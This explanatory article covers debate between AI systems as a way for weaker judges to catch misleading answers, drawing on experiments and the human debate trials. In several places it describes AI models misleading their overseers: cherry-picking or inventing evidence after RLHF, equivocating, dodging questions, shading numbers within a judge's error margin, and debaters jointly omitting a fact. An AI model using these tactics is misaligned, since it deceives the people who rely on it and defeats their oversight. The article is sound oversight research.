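# Catching a misleading AI answer through debate

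## How a debate works and why a challenger might expose a misleading answer

Debate is a method for checking the answers of an AI system that knows more than the people who rely on it. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which side is right or whether the answer stands. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors. Researchers consider it part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work the supervisors cannot fully check.

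Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer can't check whether the reply is true, so she judges it by how it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people grading chatbot answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors.

Experience with a bad adviser doesn't always teach people to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for whatever answer the experimenters gave it. When participants weren't told the correct answers afterwards, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, the figures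 were 21% and 67%, so they did learn whom to trust. Outside experiments, though, people usually aren't given the correct answer.

Training a language model on signals of human approval, a standard final step in building one, can make its wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model this way, then gave readers three minutes to decide whether its answers about a long story were right. The training barely changed how often the model was right, but in one setting the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, as the model learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

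An answer can also mislead even if every statement in it is true, when what it omits leaves the judge with a false belief. Most debate experiments still use questions with one known right answer, because researchers need that answer to score the judge.

### Roles, turns and verdict

In a debate, one system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. A second system, the challenger (often called the "critic" in papers), looks for faults in the answer and argues against it. They take turns, and some turns are rebuttals, which reply to what the other side has just said. A judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, either as a choice or as a probability.

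In one common format, the organisers assign each of two debaters an answer to defend, and exactly one answer is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this format with people in every role, many of them from New York University's debate team. The question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then alternated, writing up to 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to hear more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5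 debated. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time because speaking second can sway a judge.

In the other common format, a proposer gives its own answer and a challenger responds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the proposer solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The challenger then said whether it agreed, and the judge ruled on the solution. Because the challenger may agree, it doesn't have to attack a good answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried two instructions for the challenger on mathematics problems: confirm correct solutions and criticise only faults that matter, or make the strongest case against the solution whatever its merits. In some runs the proposer also gave a rebuttal.

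Assigning each debater an answer suits experiments, but outside the laboratory few questions come with two candidate answers and a guarantee that one is true. Someone with a single chatbot answer is closer to the proposer-challenger format. At Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a listener objected that people mostly find the truth through something like peer review, where an author defends a claim she believes and a reviewer probes it. Bowman, who worked on the New York study, replied that peer review works because we trust people to argue for what they believe, and that nobody should assume this of a language model. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was a better comparison. The choice of format therefore depends partly on how far one trusts the systems to choose their own side.

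### What to compare a debate with

A judge in a debate hears from AI systems that know more than she does, and some of what they say would help her even if nobody challenged it. Comparing her with a judge who heard nothing would credit the challenger with all of that help. Researchers therefore usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, let the judge ask questions, and doubled the length limits so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The difference disappeared when GPT-4, now an old model, was the debater.

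Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a persuasive expert may be lying and the judge cannot tell. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday users are already in a consultancy when they decide whether to accept one model's answer.

However, making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time makes it easy to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that a win for debate then shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is true but unsurprising. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose which answer to argue for, reasoning that if truth is easier to argue for, a system trained to convince will choose it. One reply to Roger's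 post disputes that truth is easier to argue for. A non-expert can find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational plausible, and an argument that it is irrational plausible too, if she hears them separately. She has to choose between them only when she hears them side by side.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the open version, and the results favour that reply. AI judges found a consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When one debater chose its side and another opposed it, judges did slightly worse when the choice was right and much better at spotting when it was wrong. Open consultancy is the fair comparison for a proposer-challenger debate because it removes only the challenger. The judge's performance alone is still worth recording, because on tasks where the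 debaters had no text hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate over a judge who answered the question unaided.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday.

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should travel. Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't grade that answer alone, because Alaska may be pleasant but somewhere else may be better. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped here. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because her passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of her passport, and Alaska now looks right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.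 They continue until one of them gives up, having nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. By then the debate has narrowed a broad question to whether two weeks is soon enough, which the judge can answer because she knows her travel dates.

The stopping rule matters because the judge could have felt sure after Bob's first turn, before hearing about the passport, and again after Alice's second, before hearing about the fast service. Real judges do stop too soon. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in the New York debates, the judge had ended the session after a single round or right after changing sides, before anyone could answer her latest reasoning.

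Alice is also not allowed to change her answer. If she switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The debaters don't list every consideration, such as beaches or the weather in February. Each picks the strongest reply available, so one line of argument can stand in for all the others (Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory). A proposer who expects the strongest reply does best to open with an answer that has no good reply.

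A second example, from a guessing game that OpenAI staff played informally, suggests why the liar would be the one to run out of replies. The judge cannot see a photograph and must decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it and needs further lies to support it, while Alice only has to describe the photograph. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, the honest player tended to win.

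### The premises

Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. It holds in a given debate only if the challenger finds the fault. In 46% of the judges' errors in the New York debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally skilled, but the challenger may well share the false belief that caused the other copy's error.

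Finding the fault helps only if the challenger can also show it. Irving and colleagues note that people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. The New York study used certified quotations for this reason.

The challenger also needs an incentive to speak up, and the original game provides one by making one side's gain the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly but decided against it because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

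The judge also has to recognise a good objection, which is doubtful where people weigh an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether lying is still the harder task once the dispute moves beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and that concern remains fair.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues tried it on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its lit pixels, chosen at random. On its own, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had six. The judge then chose between the two named digits and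 was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on its own and 85.2% of the time with the debate.

The scoring offsets much of the advantage the judge gets from choosing between two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues played nine games for each picture, one for every possible lie, and gave the picture to the liar if any of the lies worked. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance mattered more to the gain in accuracy. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

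The set-up still favored debate. The dishonest player could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake one, and a picture of a 5 probably has more pixels that support a 5 than any other digit. The players were search programs that could test thousands of continuations on the judge itself before each move, so the honest player could predict very well what would convince the judge. The experimenters also made that player honest, which removed most of the uncertainty that a debate in words would have. One rule did hurt the honest player. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so nobody could disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke. The experiment is good evidence that six pixels picked by two opponents can help a judge more than six picked at random, but it is weak evidence about debates in words.

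### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true answer. It doesn't distinguish wrong acceptance, where the judge accepts a wrong answer, from wrong rejection, where she rejects a right one. In an invented case with 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Judge with proposer only | Judge with proposer and challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 42 |
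| Right answers rejected (wrong rejection) | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 | 28 |
| Wrong answers accepted (wrong acceptance) | 24 | 12 |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The challenger has left accuracy unchanged, but it has halved the wrong acceptances, from 60% of the wrong answers to 30%, and tripled the wrong rejections, from 10% of the right answers to 30%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the proposer is right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 85% without the challenger and 70% with it. A judge who accepted every answer would score 90%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make much the same point in arguing against accuracy as a measure of oversight, since blind trust in a mostly truthful AI would score higher than any form of oversight.

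Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. On three of them, adding a challenger cut the rate of wrong acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed roughly level. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

### Checking an answer or training a system

Someone can hold a debate over a single answer and act on the verdict. A developer can also hold thousands of debates and use the verdicts as a reward, so that the system learns to give answers that win. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the proposer's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the challenger's was the remaining share.

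If the judge wrongly accepts an answer during a check, one bad answer gets through, but during training the same mistake rewards whatever produced the answer, so the system will do it again. For training, the important quantity is therefore how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure directly. They take the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the AI's answer when it argues for the true one, and subtract the logarithm of that probability when it argues for the false one. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The AI does better by arguing for the truth in this example, but the judge still thinks its false answer is more likely right than wrong.

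Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. In their plan, the trained system can give its answer without a debate, so readers see no challenge to that answer and depend on the training having worked.

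## Which reply exposes which kind of misleading claim

An answer can mislead because a statement in it is false, because a step in the reasoning doesn't follow, because a word changes meaning partway through, or because it frames the question wrongly. A challenger who picks the wrong reply can be right and still lose. Correcting a fact does nothing, for example, against an answer whose facts are all true and whose framing is wrong. (If the answer misleads by omission, the challenger has to supply the missing fact.)

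| How the answer misleads | Reply that exposes it | What the judge can then do |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is false | Quote the source or give a counterexample | Read the passage or try the case |
| A step doesn't follow | Name the step | Examine one step instead of the whole argument |
| A word changes meaning | Make the proposer define it before it knows where the attack will come | Hold every use of the word to one definition |
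| The framing is loaded | Argue about which answer is better overall | Compare two framings with what she wanted to know |

### False statements and invalid steps

The best reply to a false statement about a document is a quotation, provided the judge can trust that it is genuine. One counterexample is enough to refute a false general claim, and the judge can check it herself.

Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem where the input is a number of points and a target total, and the task is to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes add up to that total. A point's branch is the point plus everything below it. The proposer's program accepted some targets that no tree can reach. Without a challenger, the judge, an AI model, went through the examples in the problem, found no fault and accepted the program. In the debate, the challenger pointed out that n points always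 give a total of at least 2n − 1. The judge then tried three points with a target of 3, a case neither debater had run. The program produced branches of size 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, and the judge rejected the program.

The challenger should name the invalid step in an argument, so that the judge can look for a case where that step's premises hold but its conclusion fails. If the challenger says only that the final answer is wrong, the judge has to reassess the whole argument. In a pilot debate on mathematics, also from Elasky and colleagues, the proposer assumed without proof that the best sequence falls by the same amount each time. The whole argument depended on that assumption, but the challenger accepted it and went on to the arithmetic.

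The final answer happened to be right, so pointing out the bad step would have discredited the argument but not the answer. A judge who has to rule on the answer should treat a bad step as a loss of support for it, not as proof that it is false.

One way to get specific objections is to make the challenger say what it is attacking. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives each challenger a list of attacks and requires it to pick one. The list follows ASPIC+, a formal theory of argument that separates attacks on a premise, on a conclusion and on the step between them. Attacks on premises include objections that a definition is too broad or too narrow, that a claim makes no testable prediction, and that a confident claim rests on weak evidence. Requiring a choice is an easy way to discourage vague complaints. But the list also includes objections that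 a position has bad moral consequences or harms particular people, and those have no bearing on whether a factual claim is true.

### The trials with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people to find out which tricks work, and described them in *Writeup* (2020). Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who didn't. The honest debater defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one and could use any trick. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

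At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This didn't work reliably, even with very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with questions of their own. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the result would still hold if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and demanded that the honest side explain something else. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating the most appealing parts of their cases.

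Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that more careful judges wouldn't solve this. If two physicists each say that the other's argument has a flaw, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which argument to examine. The debaters do know, so the rules should make them reveal which one it is.

The team therefore rewrote the rules so that each round had a narrower topic than the one before:

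- Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and then objects to the other side's claims.
- The debater under attack either concedes an objection or contests it. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.
- Both sides write at the same time, and both must make a case of their own. The team had noticed that honest debaters did worse when they only attacked a case that the other side had already laid out well.

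The team made the test hard by letting the dishonest debater choose which contested objection to pursue. In a later version, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can keep giving up points until the debate reaches it and then win them back, while a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to attack a sound argument never recovers them.

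The team gave up on statistical comparisons because it learned more from quick attempts to break the rules. The trials are therefore good evidence of which tricks people use but weak evidence of how often the new rules stop them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for outsiders who were good at physics and at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges in that test had passed a screening and had five minutes to assess the final round.

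### Cross-examination

The narrower rules also made it easier to mislead by using the same word in different senses. A debater with 250 characters can't define every term, and a judge who looks at one small piece of an argument doesn't see how the word was used elsewhere.

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does sink lower and displace more water, but the ice and the air together don't. If the honest side denied that the displacement rises, the dishonest side could say it meant the ice alone. If the honest side denied that the tub overflows, the dishonest side could say it meant the ice and the air. Each half of the argument is defensible on some reading of "the iceberg", but no reading supports both. In a similar move, which philosophers call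 the motte-and-bailey fallacy, someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

Asking what an ambiguous word means often works when there are only two readings. It works less well when the debate involves many unfamiliar concepts, because there isn't room to define them all, and a debater who answers late already knows which definition would help. The judge can't just penalise ambiguity, since honest debaters are ambiguous too.

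Barnes told Filan that her first idea was to make debaters list in advance every claim they would rely on, but a debate can go in far too many directions for that. The solution, which came out of a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss, was to put the question to a version of the debater that hasn't seen the later turns.

Under the rules in the write-up, the challenger picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of the debater, as it was immediately after making the statement, answers in up to 200 characters. The challenger can ask the question about ten times and choose which exchange to show the judge in place of an argument of its own. This is easy with a language model, because the organiser only has to run the model again on a transcript that stops at the statement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*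 (2025) describes the same method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

The copy in the iceberg debate doesn't know whether the honest side is about to attack the claim about displacement or the claim about overflowing, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. What the honest side does next depends on the answer:

- If the copy says "the ice alone", the honest side grants that the displacement of the ice rises and denies that the tub must overflow.
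- If the copy says "the ice and the air", the honest side denies that the displacement rises.
- If the copy's answers vary, the honest side asks several times and shows the judge two that conflict.
- If the copy refuses to answer, the honest side rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the refusal. The debater then can't easily rest its case on the statement.

In a simpler example from the write-up, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the debater gets five by counting 5 twice, once in each half of the range. When questioned, the copy says that "between" means above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the count of two is wrong. If the copy had included 5, the two halves would have overlapped, and the debater couldn't have added the counts together.

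Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that most researchers believe is larger and that includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out.

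Suppose a proposer lies about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The challenger asks for the state of the computation halfway through, says which half contains the error, and repeats this on that half. After n rounds, the judge has only one step to check. This fails if a state is too long for the judge to read, because the proposer can then only summarise the halfway state. The summary may fit some states that follow from the beginning and others that lead to the end, but none that do both. The challenger can solve this by questioning a copy of the proposer from the start of the debate, asking for individual digits of the halfway state as needed, so that nobody has to write out the whole state. Real debaters have limited computing power, though, and an argument can be so long that neither side can find the error in it.

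There is less practical evidence for cross-examination. The team found it promising in several examples, but people can't be copied, so the human debates needed a substitute. A debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there, which relied on both sides acting in good faith.

Barnes and colleagues also worry that training AI systems under this rule could be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its opponent can't predict its answers but all its own copies give the same answer. Since the opponent is also a copy, there may be no stable strategy that achieves both.

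### A worked exchange

In this invented example, a clinic manager asks an AI whether a new check-in system has worked well enough to buy for her other clinics.

The proposer says yes, arguing that patients now see a doctor sooner because waiting time fell from 50 minutes to 35. The challenger replies that "waiting time" is a vague term and that figures like these often mislead. The proposer answers that both figures come from the clinic's log and that the challenger hasn't found a mistake in them.

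The manager now has two numbers from the proposer that she can look up and a complaint from the challenger. She may agree that the term is vague, but she can't tell whether that matters, and the challenger hasn't given her anything to check. She could reasonably side with the proposer.

In the fourth turn, the challenger says more precisely that the figures may refer to the wait for a nurse, and that a shorter wait for a nurse wouldn't necessarily get anyone to a doctor sooner. The proposer replies that by "waiting time" it meant the wait for a doctor, so its conclusion stands. In the sixth turn, the challenger questions a copy of the proposer taken just after its opening turn and asks when the wait ends. The copy says it ends when the patient sees a nurse. The challenger shows the manager this answer and points her to another line in the log, where the average time from arrival to seeing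 a doctor rose from 82 minutes to 84.

The manager can now settle this by reading two lines of the log. If the wait ends with the nurse, the figures are right but patients don't see a doctor sooner. If it ends with the doctor, the figures are wrong. She doesn't have to decide which debater seems more honest, though the proposer's change of definition is some evidence about that too.

Here the log would have been enough without the copy's answer. Cross-examination matters more when the judge has no log to consult and each possible meaning of the claim would take several turns to refute, because the challenger can use the copy's answer to decide which meaning to refute.

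### Arguing about which answer is better

In the human trials, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made only true claims within that breakdown. An opponent who has to dispute one claim at a time can't refute an argument like this.

AI judges are misled in the same way. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new grid. In at least 89% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule, without testing whether the rule was right. In one case with no challenger, the AI defending the answer described the correct grid as four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The judge carefully confirmed the cells that fitted this description, but didn't test the description on a worked example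 that would have shown it was wrong.

Barnes and colleagues dealt with loaded framing by letting debaters object to the structure of an argument as well as to single claims. The judge then decides whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. The team later added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything said in that round. A challenger who accepts every individual claim can use that question to argue that the claims together give the wrong impression. Elasky and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judge should write a short comparison of the proposer's and challenger's framings before ruling, or name the check that would best distinguish them.

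Asking which answer is better also avoids disputes over what counts as true. Barnes gave Filan the philosophers' example "the king of France is bald". France has no king, so it is hard to call the sentence true or false, but "France has no king" is plainly a better answer to a question about the king's hair. A hedged answer can also be better than a confident one if the challenger shows that the confidence is unjustified. Which answer is better also depends on why someone is asking. Filan, who grew up in Australia and lives in the United States, pointed out that "yes" is an accurate answer to whether he is Australian, but a bad one for someone who wants to know where he lives.

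The drawback is that debaters can take "better" as an invitation to argue about the consequences of the verdict. Barnes described an American student debating team that argued, in effect, that the judges should pick its answer because doing so would make debating more fun, which would benefit students. That could be true but irrelevant to the question. Barnes doubted that rules could exclude such arguments without also excluding questions about what someone ought to do. For a factual question, an organiser can at least tell the judge what decision the answer is meant to inform, and ask which answer would serve that decision better.

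### What good replies share, and how they fail

Effective replies are specific and relevant to the verdict, and the judge can check them without trusting the speaker. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding challengers for such objections, like a small counterexample or a statement of which premise would change the verdict, rather than for merely disagreeing.

The speaker's credibility matters little if the judge can check the point, as one of their debates shows. The challenger noticed that the proposer's grid contained the input pattern twice, which looked odd, but it couldn't suggest a better grid, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge went back to the objection, found that the pattern appeared only once in each of the worked examples, and correctly rejected the answer both debaters had endorsed. Under the rules of the human trials, by contrast, judges could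 treat anything both debaters agreed on as true, which is risky when the debaters are copies of one model and may share a mistake.

An objection can be specific, checkable and true but still irrelevant. If the challenger in the clinic example had pointed out that the log was missing two Sundays, the manager could have confirmed it, but two Sundays wouldn't change the result. Requiring the challenger to say how an objection would change the verdict helps filter out such points. The judge still has to assess relevance herself because, as a commenter on the write-up observed, a dishonest debater caught on a point will start arguing that it is irrelevant. She can learn little from the number of objections, since a debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection that has a better chance than that.

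A harmless ambiguity can also make an honest debater look dishonest. Suppose that the wait for a nurse and the wait for a doctor had both fallen by 15 minutes. An honest proposer might use "waiting time" loosely, and two of its copies might define it differently because the difference didn't matter. A challenger who can ask ten times and choose which answers to show could present this as a lie. The danger was greater in the human trials because judges were told in the rules that one debater never misleads, and that a debater should lose if there is clear evidence that it misled. Another comment on the write-up raised a similar problem, in which someone asks a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies are likely to disagree. The judge's best protection is to ask whether the answer would be wrong under either meaning. If it is right under both, the contradiction shouldn't count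 for much.

Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks and found ambiguous instructions in 552 of them. Under one task's instructions, both the start date and the end date were included, so a program given 1 to 10 January should return ten dates, but the hidden test required nine. A challenger could truthfully say that a program that followed the instructions would fail the test, and win without finding anything wrong with the program. Barnes's team had similar trouble with physics puzzles that turned out to have a second defensible answer. They later appointed someone who hadn't seen the debate to settle what the question meant, which is a sensible precaution whenever a question is loosely worded.

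Finally, a debater can survive all of these replies and still steer the judge, because cross-examination fixes what a statement means but leaves the debater free to choose among acceptable statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show this for a mathematical version of cross-examination. A debater states a probability for each step of a computation, and its opponent can stop the debate and have the judge test the latest one. The judge can only estimate the true probability from samples, so the test has to allow a margin of error, and a debater can shade every number within that margin and still win. Each number reveals very little about something the judge never asked about, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a further check for discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which reduces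 this steering without eliminating it and gives the judge more work.

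## How to bring out what a true but one-sided answer leaves out

Quotations and counterexamples work against an answer that contains a mistake. But if every sentence is true, the challenger has nothing to refute, so it has to add the facts the proposer left out.

### What the challenger has to add

In this invented example, a patient asks an AI whether to take a drug that prevents strokes. The proposer says yes, because the drug halves the risk of stroke. This is true, since over five years the drug reduces strokes from 2 to 1 in 1,000 people like her. But it also causes serious bleeding in 3 of every 1,000. The proposer mentions neither the
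size of the original risk nor the bleeding.

If 1,000 people like her take the drug, one avoids a stroke and three have a serious bleed. The drug is worth taking only if a stroke is more than three times as bad as a bleed. Some patients will think it is, since strokes can disable people, but "halves the risk" made a close decision look obvious. For a patient whose risk of stroke is 40 in 1,000, the same sentence would be good advice, because the drug would prevent 20 strokes for every three bleeds.

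A challenger that says only that every drug has side effects doesn't help the patient decide. If it adds only her stroke risk before treatment, she sees a small benefit and no harm, so she has no reason to refuse the drug. If it adds only the bleeding rate, she has to compare "half the stroke risk" with "3 in 1,000", and half sounds much bigger. The challenger needs to put the benefit and the harm in the same units by saying that for every 1,000 people like her, the drug prevents one stroke and causes three serious bleeds.

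The opposing debater has to prove that the drug causes the bleeding, ideally by quoting a trial that compared people who took the drug with people who didn't. If 3 in 1,000 people bleed with or without the drug, the drug isn't to blame. The people in the trial should resemble the patient. The proposer may reply that a stroke is far worse than a bleed, which is a fair argument about the choice the patient faces.

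### AI judges and selected truths

AI judges are vulnerable to this kind of selection. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models selections of true social media posts about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Each selection hinted at a false or unverified rumour. Proprietary models adopted the rumour 74.4% of the time on average, and models with public weights did so 70.6% of the time. The rate was 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 42.4% for the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku.

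A second AI then judged the conclusions of several misled models. Access to the original posts helped only modestly, and AIs in this role accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time. Rereading a one-sided selection doesn't reveal what is missing. The experiment shows how serious the problem is without a challenger, though all of the models tested are now old. It doesn't measure how much a challenger would help, because nobody argued for the other side.

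### Why suspicion alone isn't enough

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied persuaders who can withhold facts but can't forge them. Their first major result was that a judge may not need a challenger if the judge assumes the worst about anything the persuader doesn't prove. Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspection report with a score from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they think a car is worth. A seller with a score of 100 will show the report. Buyers then know that a seller who doesn't show a report has a score of at most 99, so a seller with 99 will show the report too, and so on down to the worst car. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, traces this argument, known as unravelling, to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

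A patient could treat the proposer's silence about bleeding the same way, but only if she knew that bleeding was a possible side effect. Otherwise, she wouldn't notice that the proposer hadn't mentioned it.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the persuader may not have the information. Suppose only half the sellers have a report and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A seller with a bad report can now pass for a seller with none. In the model Lipman presents for this case, from a 1985 paper by Dye, buyers should value a silent seller's car at about 41. That is the average across sellers without a report, whose cars average 50, and sellers with scores below 41, whose cars average about 21. A seller with a score of 30 therefore does better by keeping quiet. Similarly, when an AI model leaves out a fact, the judge can't easily tell whether the model is hiding it or doesn't have it.

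### What an opponent adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. They found that a sophisticated judge who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

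Suppose the judge takes everything she hears at face value. If her verdict favours the proposer or the challenger more than the full facts justify, the other side gains by proving all the facts to her. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known.

In the drug example, a challenger who wins if the patient declines has a reason to bring up the bleeding. If the patient's risk of stroke were 40 in 1,000, the proposer would have a reason to give that number. The patient doesn't need to know which facts to ask for.

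The opponent may not need much evidence either. In an example from Lipman, one lawyer wants a judge to set damages high and the other wants them low. Only the second lawyer has evidence, which can prove only that the damages are not some particular amount. The first lawyer names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the second lawyer disproves it, in which case the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. The first lawyer does best to name the true amount, because that is the only figure the second lawyer can't disprove.

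This works only if the lawyers speak in turn, since the second has to know which figure to attack. Some of the debate formats described earlier had both sides write at the same time so that neither could benefit from going last. When the likely fault is an omission, the challenger should see the answer before responding.

All of this assumes a challenger who knows the omitted fact, can prove it, gains from disclosing it and has room to say it.

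### When the challenger doesn't know or can't prove the fact

A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether AI models could spot news previews that mislead by omission. Standard models tended to judge misleading previews harmless. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A model trained only to label previews as misleading or not was worse at catching the misleading ones than a model whose training went beyond the label. So it seems sensible to make the challenger name the missing fact instead of just reporting that something is missing.

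A challenger who knows the fact may be unable to prove it. Lipman notes that someone with $20 can prove she has at least $10 by showing $10, but can never prove that she has no more money hidden. For the same reason, a proposer can't prove that a drug has no further side effects, while a challenger can prove that it has one by quoting the trial. So it is reasonable to expect the challenger to name the omission.

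If the manufacturer never published the bleeding results, the challenger can only point out that the proposer hasn't given any. The patient should then become somewhat less confident in the drug, as a car buyer does when the seller stays silent, but she shouldn't assume the worst unless she has reason to think the proposer has the results.

### When both sides gain from silence

The most dangerous failure is when both debaters leave out the same fact, because nothing in the transcript looks wrong. Suppose one debater recommends drug A and the other recommends drug B, and both drugs cause a serious bleed in 3 in 1,000 people. One debater wins if the other loses, but neither gains by mentioning the bleeding because it counts equally against both drugs. They argue about which drug prevents more strokes, and the patient takes one of them. If she can also refuse both drugs, and both debaters lose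 if she does, each has an incentive to keep quiet about the bleeding.

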